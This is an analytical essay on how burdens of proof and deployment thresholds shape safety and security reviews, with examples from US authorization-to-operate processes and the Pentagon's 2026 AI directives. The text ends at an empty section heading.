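# When safety reviews are called obstacles: how the burden of proof shifts in deployment decisions

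## What a burden of proof means in a deployment decision

Organisations that run risky technology, from armies to AI companies, usually check a system before they use it. A safety review is any such check, including a security check, that can delay a deployment, attach conditions to it or stop it. Many reviews end without a clear answer, and the organisation still has to decide whether to deploy. Its burden of proof, a term from law, is the rule it follows in those cases, whether or not the rule is written down. Leaders who want to deploy faster sometimes call safety reviews obstacles, which can change that rule.

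Suppose a reviewer has doubts about a system that launches tomorrow because it did something odd in two test runs, which the reviewer has not managed to reproduce. Somebody has to decide by morning whether to launch, although the reviewer cannot prove that the system has a fault and the team that built it cannot prove otherwise.

### Three parts of the burden

A burden of proof determines who must produce evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if it is inconclusive. The legal scholar Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, treats these as separate problems, and they are separate in the launch example too.

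Whoever must produce the evidence spends the night looking for an explanation of the two odd runs, and a reviewer would probably have less access to the code than the team. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for putting the duty on AI developers partly because they have more and earlier information than regulators, and some of what they know is hard to hand over. The burden of producing evidence is usually easy to meet. In court, according to *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, the standard for producing evidence is much lower than the standard for persuading whoever decides the facts. Two odd test runs might be enough to oblige the team to answer but far too little to stop the launch.

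Some industries set a numerical standard for the evidence. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. For advanced AI, the paper similarly proposes that a regulator set a ceiling for each kind of risk (for example, one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons) and require the developer to show that its risk is below it.

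A burden of proof also sets the default, which is what happens if nobody proves anything. Whoever carries the burden and fails to meet it loses. In Kaplow's examples, people get no driving licence until they show they can drive, and they stay free unless someone shows that they need to be confined.

An institution can change one part of the burden of proof without changing the others. For example, it could require the same documents from developers as last year, but rule that a system launches unless a reviewer proves a fault by Friday. Developers would still do all the paperwork, but an inconclusive review would no longer stop the launch.

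### How US agencies write it down

The US government has a formal version of this for its computer systems. An authorization to operate (ATO) is a decision that a system may run, signed by a senior official called the authorizing official. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the standards that federal agencies follow, defines an ATO as including the official's explicit acceptance of the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country.

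Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the side that wants to deploy produces the evidence. The system's owner assembles security plans, assessment reports and a list of planned repairs. The authorizing official then grants or denies the authorization, and cannot delegate the acceptance of risk. At the US Department of Defense, every system needs a valid authorization before it begins operating, so the side that wants to deploy also loses if the evidence falls short. The department restates that policy in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), where it concedes that it has no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

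The default is less strict than it sounds. A system whose team skipped steps can still get an authorization to operate (ATO) with conditions. An AI model doesn't need its own ATO, because only the infrastructure it runs on needs one. Adding a model to an authorized system typically requires a cybersecurity assessment but not a new ATO, unless the authorizing official wants one.

A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to go ahead despite a known risk. In February 2023, the chief information security officer of the Social Security Administration, which runs the US public pension system, signed one for security controls that the agency had not yet assessed, stating that they concerned "areas of lower risk". The agency's auditors, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2024), wrote in *Security Assessment and Authorization Process* that the unimplemented controls undermined the agency's ability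 to protect its systems.

A waiver is permission to skip a requirement. Under the White House memo M-25-21, federal agencies can grant waivers for "high-impact" AI that does not meet the memo's minimum safeguards. They must track each waiver, report it to the White House budget office and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Some decisions require both a waiver and a risk acceptance. For example, a Pentagon official who decides not to monitor an AI system in operation has to document the accepted risk and file an exception to policy.

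### The deployment threshold

None of these definitions yields a figure for how much doubt should stop a launch. A simple model does. Let p be the chance that the system has a serious fault, H the loss from deploying a faulty system, and D the loss from holding back a sound one. Count the two correct decisions, deploying a sound system and holding back a faulty one, as zero. Deploying then has an expected loss of pH, and holding has an expected loss of (1 − p)D. Deploying is better if

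pH < (1 − p)D

Adding pD to both sides gives p(D + H) < D, and therefore

p < D / (D + H)

The right-hand side is the deployment threshold. Medicine has long used the same reasoning. Pauker and Kassirer's classic model gives the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. *The threshold model revisited* returns to this question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule for releasing AI models, using odds instead of probabilities.

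The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to D. If both grow tenfold, the threshold stays the same, so high stakes alone don't justify caution or speed. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials, where high stakes make both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions worse. The standard should change when one loss grows relative to the other. For example, an examiner should require more certainty about a driver who will carry hazardous cargo than about an ordinary driver.

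Suppose H is 100 and D is 5, in any unit, so the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. The reviewer and the team agree that p is 10%, perhaps because one in ten earlier systems of this kind turned out to have a serious fault. The expected loss is 10 from deploying and 4.5 from holding, so the institution holds the system. Its leaders then decide that delay is worse than they had thought and set D at 25, which raises the threshold to 25/125, or 20%. The expected loss from deploying is still 10, but the expected loss from holding is now 22.5, so the institution launches the system even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

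The change isn't necessarily improper. If the harm from delay really is 25, using the old figure held back systems that should have been running. But the case for the change then depends on evidence about delay, and someone should be able to produce it.

The "more likely than not" standard used in ordinary civil lawsuits fits this model only if H and D are equal. If H is 100 and D is 5, a reviewer who showed a 49% chance of a serious fault would lose under that standard, and the institution would accept an expected loss of 49 to avoid one of about 2.6.

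### When the evidence leaves a range

In the launch example, nobody knows that p is 10%. Suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 1% and 30%. If the team must show that the system is safe, the institution holds the system, because p could be as high as 30%, which is above the threshold whether that is 4.8% or 20%. If the reviewer must show that the system is unsafe, the institution deploys it, because p could be as low as 1%, which is below either threshold.

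| State of the evidence, and who must prove what | Delay costs 5 (threshold 4.8%) | Delay costs 25 (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| p is 10% | Hold | Deploy |
| p is 1% to 30%; the team must show the system is safe | Hold | Hold |
| p is 1% to 30%; the reviewer must show it is unsafe | Deploy | Deploy |

With this range, "show it is safe" would allow deployment only if D exceeded about 43, and "show it is unsafe" would block it only if D fell to about 1. Between those values, the burden of proof alone determines the decision. With a narrower range for p, such as 6% to 15%, both rules would hold the system with D at 5 and deploy it with D at 25, so the burden of proof would make no difference in either case.

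The burden of proof would not affect the decision if the institution settled on one best estimate and applied the formula, as a decision theorist might recommend. In Kaplow's model of permits, the default is "immaterial" except for breaking ties. Using the midpoint of the range, 15.5%, the institution would hold the system at the lower cost of delay and deploy it at the higher one. But people have to agree on the estimate, and a team with a launch tomorrow and a reviewer with two unexplained test runs are likely to favour different ends of the range.

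Wide ranges are also what testing tends to leave behind. Kaur works out how much a clean safety test of an AI model proves. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, about one in 174, at 95% confidence. A model that answered harmfully once in every thousand prompts would pass such a test 59% of the time. (This is a rate per prompt, where p is the chance that the system as a whole has a serious fault, but the gap between a clean result and proof is of the same kind.)

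How much testing is enough depends on how bad an unsafe release would be compared with a needless delay. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers the unsafe release a hundred times worse. The regulator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model answers harmfully to 1% of prompts, which is unacceptable, or to 0.5%, which is acceptable. Before releasing the model, the regulator needs 915 prompts in a row without a harmful answer. If the unacceptable rate is one in 10,000, the number rises to 92,097, while the largest test suite Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. For the 1% case, using the launch example's values in the same formula gives 595 prompts when D is 5 and 276 when D is 25. Treating delay as more harmful therefore reduces the strength of evidence a developer needs, but the developer still has to produce that evidence, and the decision still goes against the developer without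 it.

A directive from leadership can change how heavily the possible harms are weighed, who has the burden of proof, or both. An order to treat delay as more harmful moves the threshold. That judgment about delay may be right or wrong, but the team must still show that p is below the new threshold. An order that makes reviewers prove danger leaves the threshold alone but changes which end of the range for p is compared with it, so uncertainty about a system now favours launching it. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 calls for eliminating "blockers" to ATOs, testing and contracting, among other things, and lets a board waive requirements that no statute imposes. The memo could move the threshold or shift the burden of proof.

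### What the model leaves out

The formula uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1. That seems reasonable for a payroll system, where the institution can survive an occasional large loss. It works poorly when the harm can't be reversed, because a mistaken hold can be lifted but a mistaken deployment may be impossible to undo. Raising H is one way to account for this, but people would then dispute the size of H, for which there may be even less evidence than for p. Delay can also do permanent damage, for instance in a war or an epidemic.

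The model also includes only two choices, although a delay may provide useful information. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a third option for doctors, who investigate further when the probability of disease lies between the level at which they rule it out and the level at which they treat it. If p is 10%, H is 100 and D is 25, the formula favours launching. But suppose that 25 is the loss from shelving a sound system for good, that a week's delay loses only 2, and that a week of testing would reveal any fault. Testing first then has an expected loss of 1.8, against 10 for launching tomorrow. Even if the test caught only half of all faults, with no false alarms, the expected loss would be 6.8. Testing helps only if it can distinguish good systems from bad ones. Kaur shows that an attack which succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models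 provides no evidence, however high its success rate, so a week spent on it would be wasted.

A launch can also be limited to some users. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the expected harm from cyberattacks under several ways of releasing the most advanced AI models. In its illustrative figures for June 2026, expected harm was above the acceptable range if the models were opened to the public and clearly below it if they were kept inside the company. Access for vetted customers could be acceptable if independent audits showed that the safeguards were good enough. These figures rest on assumed scenarios, but a reviewer who can't justify stopping a launch may well be able to justify limiting it.

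The last gap concerns whose losses the formula counts. Suppose that 80 of the 100 units in H would fall on people outside the institution, and its leaders count only the 20 that would fall inside. With D at 5, the threshold becomes 5/25, or 20%, the same level it reached when leaders revalued delay fivefold. This can happen without anyone announcing a change of policy. On paper, the ATO guards against it, since the official has to accept the risk to other organisations and the country as well as to the agency. The opposite error is also possible. A reviewer who is blamed for a faulty system but gets no credit for a sound one has reason to count too little of D, particularly if the people who would have benefited never learn that the system existed.

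## What the 2026 directives ask of people who object

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy on January 9 in a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Much of the memo is about projects, computing power and hiring, but several clauses affect people whose job is to check a system before the military uses it. These clauses give new powers to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs AI deployments across the department, and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Most of them don't change who bears the burden of proof.

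| Clause in the January memo | What it changes | Does it move the burden of proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The department must eliminate "blockers" | The label on an objection | No |
| Moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" | How officials weigh the costs | No, but it raises the deployment threshold |
| Anyone who refuses a CDAO data request must justify it within seven days | Who must produce reasons | Yes, for data |
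| A Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that no statute imposes | Who hears the appeal | It can, one waiver at a time |
| Vendors and the CDAO must make new models deployable within 30 days of public release | What leaders measure managers on | Only if a model can go in before its review is finished |
| The CDAO reports monthly on deployment speed | What leaders measure managers on | No |

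### What counts as a blocker

Hegseth orders the department to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, authorizations to operate (ATOs), test and evaluation, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This can be read in two ways. If a blocker to an ATO is whatever keeps a team from getting one, such as a long queue, the order is to make reviews faster. But the phrase "other policies" suggests that ATOs and testing are themselves obstacles. In the same paragraph, Hegseth also asks for faster ATO reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts an ATO that another has granted, and this would make little sense if he wanted to abolish ATOs.

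Hegseth was blunter three days later in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, promising a wartime approach to people as well as policies and saying that anyone who wanted to block "can work somewhere else". Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own news report on the speech, described part of the plan as "eliminating naysayers". This language may well make people less willing to raise doubts, but on its own it doesn't change what a team must show before its system runs or what a reviewer has the power to refuse.

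Hegseth made a more substantive point in the speech when he said that barriers to data sharing, ATOs, testing and contracting are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An official who signs an ATO already accepts the risk of running a system. If waiting is also a risk, someone should compare it with the risk of running the system, as in the deployment threshold. Neither the memo nor the speech offers a way to measure D, the loss from holding back a sound system.

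In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg used similar language about the rules for classifying secret information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that he blamed existing procedures for "dysfunction" that slows innovation, in a memo that also started a trial of AI-assisted classification. An earlier public notice supported the complaint, describing high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, agreed that over-classification was a real concern but warned that an AI system might misclassify information faster than people do.

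Officials have used the words "blockers", "barriers" and "dysfunction", but apparently not "excuses". That word does not appear in the January memo, Hegseth's speech, the president's June memorandum on AI in national security, or press accounts of Feinberg's memo, and no directive is known to use it.

### Weighing delay against "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wants officials to accept the memo's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. AI researchers usually use the word to mean that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend, but in a bureaucracy it can also mean agreement between offices.

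Assuming that he meant AI systems, what the sentence implies depends on what he meant by "risks". If he was comparing the size of the two harms, then D is larger than H, the loss from deploying a faulty system, and the threshold D / (D + H) is above 50%. A reviewer who put p, the chance of a serious alignment fault, at 49% would have no grounds for holding the system. If he was comparing expected losses, which already include the probabilities, then (1 − p)D is always larger than pH, and every case would be decided in favour of deployment before any testing.

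On a milder reading, Hegseth was describing the department's work as a whole. Across hundreds of projects, slowness could harm the military more than misalignment does, even if a few of those projects are too dangerous to launch. The sentence doesn't specify which reading applies to a given system, so officials have to work that out themselves. It also covers only alignment, and not other problems a reviewer might find, such as a way for an outsider to steal data through the system.

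A second, broader instruction requires officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" and "other subjective questions" as if the country were at war. D is high in a war because delay can lead to deaths. But the memo's seven flagship projects include AI agents for office work as well as drone swarms, and a wartime value of D is much harder to justify for the office agents.

Both instructions raise the threshold, but the team that wants to deploy still carries the burden of proof.

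### Seven days to justify a refusal

The memo's rule on data does shift the burden of proof. The CDAO can order the release of any department data to users with a security clearance and a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines". Anyone who refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and he then either fixes the problem or passes it to Feinberg.

Suppose the CDAO asks for two personnel databases to train an AI system, and the official in charge of them worries that combining the two would reveal who works undercover. The CDAO has to show that its users have clearance and a purpose. The official must then explain the danger, and will probably lose if they can't. A reasonable argument for this is that the person who looks after a database probably knows best what could go wrong if it is released, just as an AI developer probably knows best what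 could go wrong with its own system.

The memo sets no standard for a good justification, so it is unclear whether a plausible worry would be enough or whether the official must demonstrate that someone could identify the undercover staff. Hegseth said in the speech only that officials had "better have a good justification". Read literally, the memo doesn't let Michael uphold a refusal, although asking for a justification would be pointless if he couldn't accept one.

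The speech also added penalties that are not in the memo. Hegseth said Feinberg would hear cases of persistent refusal and could, within the law, reassign or dismiss staff or withhold funding. An official who is unsure whether a concern is good enough therefore has a personal reason to drop it.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The memo's only sentence on the Barrier Removal Board directs Michael to establish it as a monthly board that can "waive non-statutory requirements" and escalate blockers for immediate resolution. In the speech, Hegseth called it a "SWAT team" that could bring Feinberg anything that was slowing AI down.

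A waiver can remove the burden of proof on a particular point. For example, a Pentagon policy might require a simulated attack on any AI agent before it connects to a supply network. A team that skipped the test normally couldn't connect its agent, because it would have no evidence that the agent is secure. If the Board waives the test, the team no longer needs that evidence. The reviewer can still object, but would have to show in some other way that the agent is vulnerable.

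The reach of this power depends on which requirements count as statutory. The rule that every Pentagon system needs a valid authorization before it operates is department policy, which suggests that the Board could waive it. But the authorization process also helps the department meet its duties under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, and the Board can't waive an act of Congress. The memo doesn't specify who decides which requirements are statutory.

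A project leader whose system is waiting for approval can ask the Board to remove the obstacle, but the memo creates no matching route for a reviewer who thinks a system is being deployed too early. That reviewer can still use the ordinary chain of command. Michael is not a neutral judge of these disputes. The memo under which he set up the Board also makes him one of two officials who receive the monthly reports on deployment speed, and he reviews refusals of data requests.

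The public knows almost nothing about what the Board has done. In the eleven months since the memo, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a charter for the Board, a standard of evidence or a list of waivers, so it is unclear whether the Board has waived many tests or none.

The department has become less open about its AI work in other ways. It recently renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website no longer showed its priorities or structure. Pentagon spokespersons did not provide the missing information when asked. The office doesn't run the Board, so its website isn't direct evidence about the Board's record.

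The administration has written tighter rules for exceptions elsewhere. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The January memo sets no time limit on the Board's waivers and doesn't require anyone to report them.

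### Deadlines and speed metrics

Hegseth wants the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He instructs the CDAO to arrange a schedule with vendors that "enables" this, and makes it a primary criterion for future model purchases. The instruction doesn't permit anyone to deploy a model that has not passed its review.

But if a review needs 45 days, the memo doesn't specify whether the department should miss its target or put the model into use on day 30 with the review unfinished. Only the second choice would shift the burden of proof, because reviewers would then have to find a fault within 30 days to prevent deployment.

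A month is long enough to gather some kinds of evidence, such as the 915 clean prompts that Kaur's imagined regulator needed, which a computer can run in far less time. A month is less likely to be enough to find faults that appear only after weeks of use by real staff, and critics in War on the Rocks argue that compressing evaluation in this way defeats its purpose.

The department has not always moved as fast as it wants. Hegseth announced in January that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the Pentagon's AI portal "later this month". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it arrived on August 31, along with ChatGPT. The seven-month delay could have come from a security review, a contract dispute or something else, so it is little evidence of whether reviewers can still hold a model back.

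The metrics discourage objections indirectly. Every month the CDAO must report how fast the seven flagship projects are deploying, and must also rank a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. A manager who spends an extra week on two unexplained test results will look slower in the next report. If that week uncovers a fault, the speed figures won't reflect it, though a serious failure in the field might eventually hurt the project's score for mission impact. The manager's formal duties haven't changed, but carrying them out is now more likely to count against the manager.

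One budget rule does make people justify themselves, although it concerns whether to use AI at all. Military exercises will face a funding review if they "do not meaningfully incorporate AI" and autonomous systems, so commanders who leave AI out now have to explain why.

### Recording a refusal as a risk

By the autumn, Hegseth had turned the idea that delay is an operational risk into a procedure, in a directive on weapons that shoot down or jam drones. The directive shows more clearly than the January memo what reviewers can be required to do when delay is treated this way, although it isn't an AI policy.

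Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). Anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone weapon must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an authority does nothing for 30 days, the person who made the request notifies Hegseth's office. Under a corrected version of the memo, dated November 5, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

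Suppose a base asks to use a jammer, and a reviewer fears that it would interfere with radios at a nearby airport. Previously, the reviewer might have been able to block the request by not answering it. Under the new procedure, silence sends the case to Hegseth's office, and a refusal needs written reasons. The readers of those reasons are unlikely to be patient. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a task force spokesperson as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". The department's records will list the refusal as a risk even if the reviewer is right about the airport and the refusal prevents an accident.

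The directive still moves only part of the burden of proof. The reviewer must give reasons, but the published accounts include no standard for how strong they must be. A system also seems to remain unapproved by default, since 30 days of silence leads to a complaint, not automatic approval. The base still needs evidence, because interim or conditional approvals are available only when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. The promise to cut ATO times from months to days or weeks likewise applies to systems that have already passed tests.

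The burden of proof shifts further toward objectors in weapons safety reviews. Once a weapon has passed, the services may not repeat the review for the same configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This avoids much duplicated work when nothing has changed. But someone who wants a second review must first identify such a change, and a newly discovered fault in an unchanged weapon fits that wording poorly.

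### What stays in force

NSPM-11, the June memorandum, is milder than Hegseth's. It orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which implies some barriers are necessary, but it doesn't specify who decides which ones. It also makes "assurance" one of four pillars of national security AI policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must put in place rigorous security measures, including testing and evaluation.

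The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system. Together these come close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, so the assurance pillar is in tension with Hegseth's tolerance for "imperfect alignment". Formally, the pillar should take precedence, because the president issued NSPM-11, which requires Hegseth to bring the department's policies into line with it.

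The pillar makes the agencies that adopt AI responsible for producing evidence, so a reviewer can cite it when a team has not tested its system. It helps less when the team has run tests but the results are unclear, because NSPM-11 sets no pass mark and doesn't require a system to meet one before deployment. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review, which could fill the gap. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

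A more specific Pentagon instruction took effect on September 8. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that each part of the department must verify that an AI capability's performance benchmarks and risk fixes are sufficient before deploying it. The instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. These requirements leave the burden of proof with whoever wants to deploy. But the instruction is department policy, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it.

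Congress has added duties that the Board can't waive. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Many promote faster adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards and set up a senior committee on AI policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, Section 1512 required a review of how the department secures its AI systems, with findings due to Congress by August 31. The review can expose weak checks, but it doesn't oblige anyone to hold back a particular system.

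Ordinary security certification also continues. MeriTalk reports that Daniel Corbin, a technical director at the Marine Corps, said the department may accept greater risk to meet the AI mandate. But his team still puts AI systems through the same certification as other IT, and he has to ask whether letting one onto the network would endanger everything else on it.

The department may not have enough people for this work. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, according to findings from Congress's audit agency reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

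## The case that delay is a risk and reviewers should justify it

Others treated slow approvals as a danger before Hegseth did, and many people who share that view support security checks. Hannah Hunt, who has taken software through the ATO process in the Air Force, Army and Marine Corps, wrote for the Atlantic Council in 2025 that it rests on sound principles but has become "a procedural obstacle course". On this view, reviewers who weigh only the harm a system might do ignore the people who are worse off while they wait for it.

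As an Air Force intelligence officer, Bryon Kroger investigated a failure in targeting operations and came to believe that "software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died". In his account, quoted in Carroll's *Outpaced* (2026), fixes for known problems were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". Developers had finished the software a year before the incident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Acquisition Is the Bottleneck. The Tools to Fix It Already Exist*. If Kroger is right, faster approval could have saved those people.

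Delay can also make systems less secure, because a known hole stays open while its patch awaits approval. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the length of the approval process can keep the company from bringing its more secure designs to the government's classified networks. In war, the other side also adapts during the delay. Kroger cites Ukraine, where a software update to the Starlink satellite service stopped Russian jamming at once. Hegseth likewise complained of "running a peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran an arms race.

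### How a drone swarm gets approved

Carroll, a Space Force major, wrote *Outpaced* as a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. *Outpaced* follows an invented but realistic project in which a manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, wants to field a swarm of AI-enabled drones with Air Force, Army and Navy units. The swarm has to go through NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has a preparatory step zero and six further steps.

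Before any of them, the manager has to find an authorizing official who can sign the ATO. No directory shows which official covers what. The swarm could fall under the Air Force official for aircraft, the Army official for base security, the Navy official for research or the Defense Information Systems Agency. Some officials have long backlogs, and at least one real Defense Innovation Unit project faced a backlog of more than a year. After months of asking around, the manager finds an Air Force official with the authority and the time. The search can weaken security, because it encourages teams to look for the official who asks for the least.

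In step 0, each organisation sets its own rules for applying the framework. The Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different forms and risk tolerances. The manager spends weeks or months getting access to the websites that hold these requirements. Even blank templates are sometimes restricted. Contractors often have to commit to a price before they know what an official will ask for. In a 2021 review by Congress's audit agency, three of five weapons programs had signed contracts that gave vague instructions such as "comply with the RMF" instead of stating the cybersecurity process requirements.

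Step 1 sorts systems by the sensitivity of their information, which determines how strict the requirements are. The manager also needs an unclassified copy of the swarm's software where developers can test updates, and this copy needs its own ATO. The guidance doesn't make clear whether the copy counts as a "national security system", so the manager applies the stricter requirements because switching to them halfway through would cost more.

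In step 2 the team selects controls, which are individual security requirements. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to the swarm. The manager asks the official to pick the most important ones, so that the swarm can get its ATO once it meets those and the team can add the rest later. The official wants all of them met first, fearing that the team will stop working on security once it has approval. Carroll compares the experience to an exam without a syllabus, because officials often care most about a subset of controls they haven't written down.

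Step 3 is to put the controls in place and document them. The contractor's tools could produce this evidence automatically, but the manager doubts the assessor would understand it and chooses ordinary documents instead. These may be out of date by the time the official reads them.

In step 4 an assessor who knows nothing about AI systems has a week or two to check that the swarm matches its paperwork. The assessor asks for some documents that nobody could produce for an AI model, and the engineers spend weeks rewriting their answers in the language of compliance. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater", in which people complete the checklists but nobody identifies the security risks or understands what they mean for the mission. With older technology, real assessors have demanded paperwork about physical hardware for systems that run in the cloud.

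The official makes the decision in step 5, after the swarm has waited months in a queue. Authorizing officials may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. The official sends the application back because a document is missing, although nobody has found the system insecure. Porchia and Finkenstadt (2025), in *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*, interviewed 17 Navy and Air Force personnel and report that most people discovered their mistakes only at final approval. The swarm eventually gets an ATO for one year instead of the usual maximum of three, because its funding is guaranteed for only a year.

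Step 6 is monitoring, which lasts as long as the system does. When the drones need a software fix, the manager has to decide whether it is a "significant" change, a term with no precise definition, because significant changes require another review. The manager can install the fix and hope the official agrees that it wasn't significant, or request a review and leave the operators without the fix for months. Kroger describes the harm that such a wait can cause.

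### Doing it again for the Army

An Army unit then wants to use the swarm in much the same way. Under reciprocity, the Army's authorizing official could accept the Air Force's assessment. But the official refuses, preferring different controls and a different assessment method and disagreeing with the Air Force's findings. The manager could take the dispute to the Pentagon's chief information officer, but assembles a second application because the unit needs the drones soon. The swarm also handles raw intelligence data, so it needs a further ATO from the intelligence agencies, which have their own requirements.

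The Department of Defense had a rule for such disputes before Hegseth arrived. In *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), its deputy secretary expected officials to reuse each other's tests "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great". This makes acceptance the default. The Army official has to show that the risk is too great, not just give reasons for refusing, although the memo doesn't define "too great".

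The burden of proof is easier to shift here than at a first review, because the developer has already produced evidence and one official has found it sufficient. But an ATO covers the people and procedures around a system as well as its software. If the Army unit connected the drones to a different network, the Air Force's assessment might not cover the main danger.

Officials sometimes repeat reviews for reasons other than caution. The DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* (2021) examined four parts of the department and found that two had not used reciprocity properly. Officials at the Defense Logistics Agency had wrongly concluded that the policy didn't apply to their systems and did not consider parts of it a priority. The Defense Human Resources Activity was reorganising and had not yet assigned anyone the work.

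### Why refusal is the safe choice

An authorizing official can expect to answer for approving a system that later leaks secrets but, Carroll argues, usually can't be held to account for delaying a sound one, even if it was badly needed. Asking for another document is also easy to defend. Kroger made a similar point in *Solving DOD's Software Dilemma With Continuous Authorizations to Operate*, a sponsored story in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said commanders have plenty of freedom to accept risk, but few want to have to explain a major breach to Congress.

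Some made-up numbers illustrate how far this could distort decisions. In the launch example, the institution loses 100 from a faulty deployment and 25 from a needless delay, so its threshold is a 20% chance of a fault. Suppose the official personally feels a tenth of the first loss, through blame, and a hundredth of the second. The official then loses 10 from a faulty deployment and 0.25 from a needless delay, so the official's threshold is about 2.4%. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the institution would do better to deploy the swarm, but the official would do better to refuse.

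Other people in the process have the opposite bias. A program manager's superiors want a working system on time and within budget, and they rarely count good security as an achievement. Contractors would rather build new features than pay for compliance work. The troops who use a system are more likely to suffer from a slow network or a software crash than a targeted cyberattack, so they may see security controls mainly as a nuisance.

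The Pentagon separates security approval from purchasing so that security doesn't give way to cost and schedule. An authorizing official who ignores the schedule is therefore doing roughly what the designers intended. But nobody has to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from weak security. The manager blames the official's queue for delays, the official blames the contractor's paperwork, and the contractor blames changing requirements.

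One remedy is to make the same person responsible for the risk of approving a system and the risk of delaying it. The Department of the Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025) makes corps commanders the authorizing officials for networks that their troops use in the field, so a commander who delays a system also has to fight without it. The Army doesn't let these commanders accept risk beyond their own network's firewall, presumably because they might care too little about a breach that spreads to someone else's network.

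### From the harm of delay to a duty to give reasons

Most authorizing officials don't command the troops who are waiting. For them, the argument for a duty to justify delay goes roughly like this:

1. Holding back a sound system harms the people who would have used it or benefited from it.
2. The official who holds it back sees and bears little of that harm, but would get much of the blame for a breach.
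3. Such an official will sometimes hold back systems that the institution ought to deploy.
4. An official who has to give reasons will think harder about the harm of delay, and someone else can check the reasoning.

Reviewers should therefore have to justify a refusal or a long delay.

A reviewer who knows about the harm from delay still has little reason to act on it if only a breach could damage the reviewer's career. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the harm being invisible to reviewers, though people who make it sometimes say it is. That is hard to believe of a reviewer who gets regular calls from frustrated program managers, even if the reviewer may never meet the people in the field.

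Congress has accepted at least part of the conclusion. According to Carroll, Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 provides for deadlines, appeals and written justification for delays. The section may not help the swarm much, because the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the mandatory timelines as applying to "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications", and a drone does much of its computing on its own hardware.

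### How much harm does delay do?

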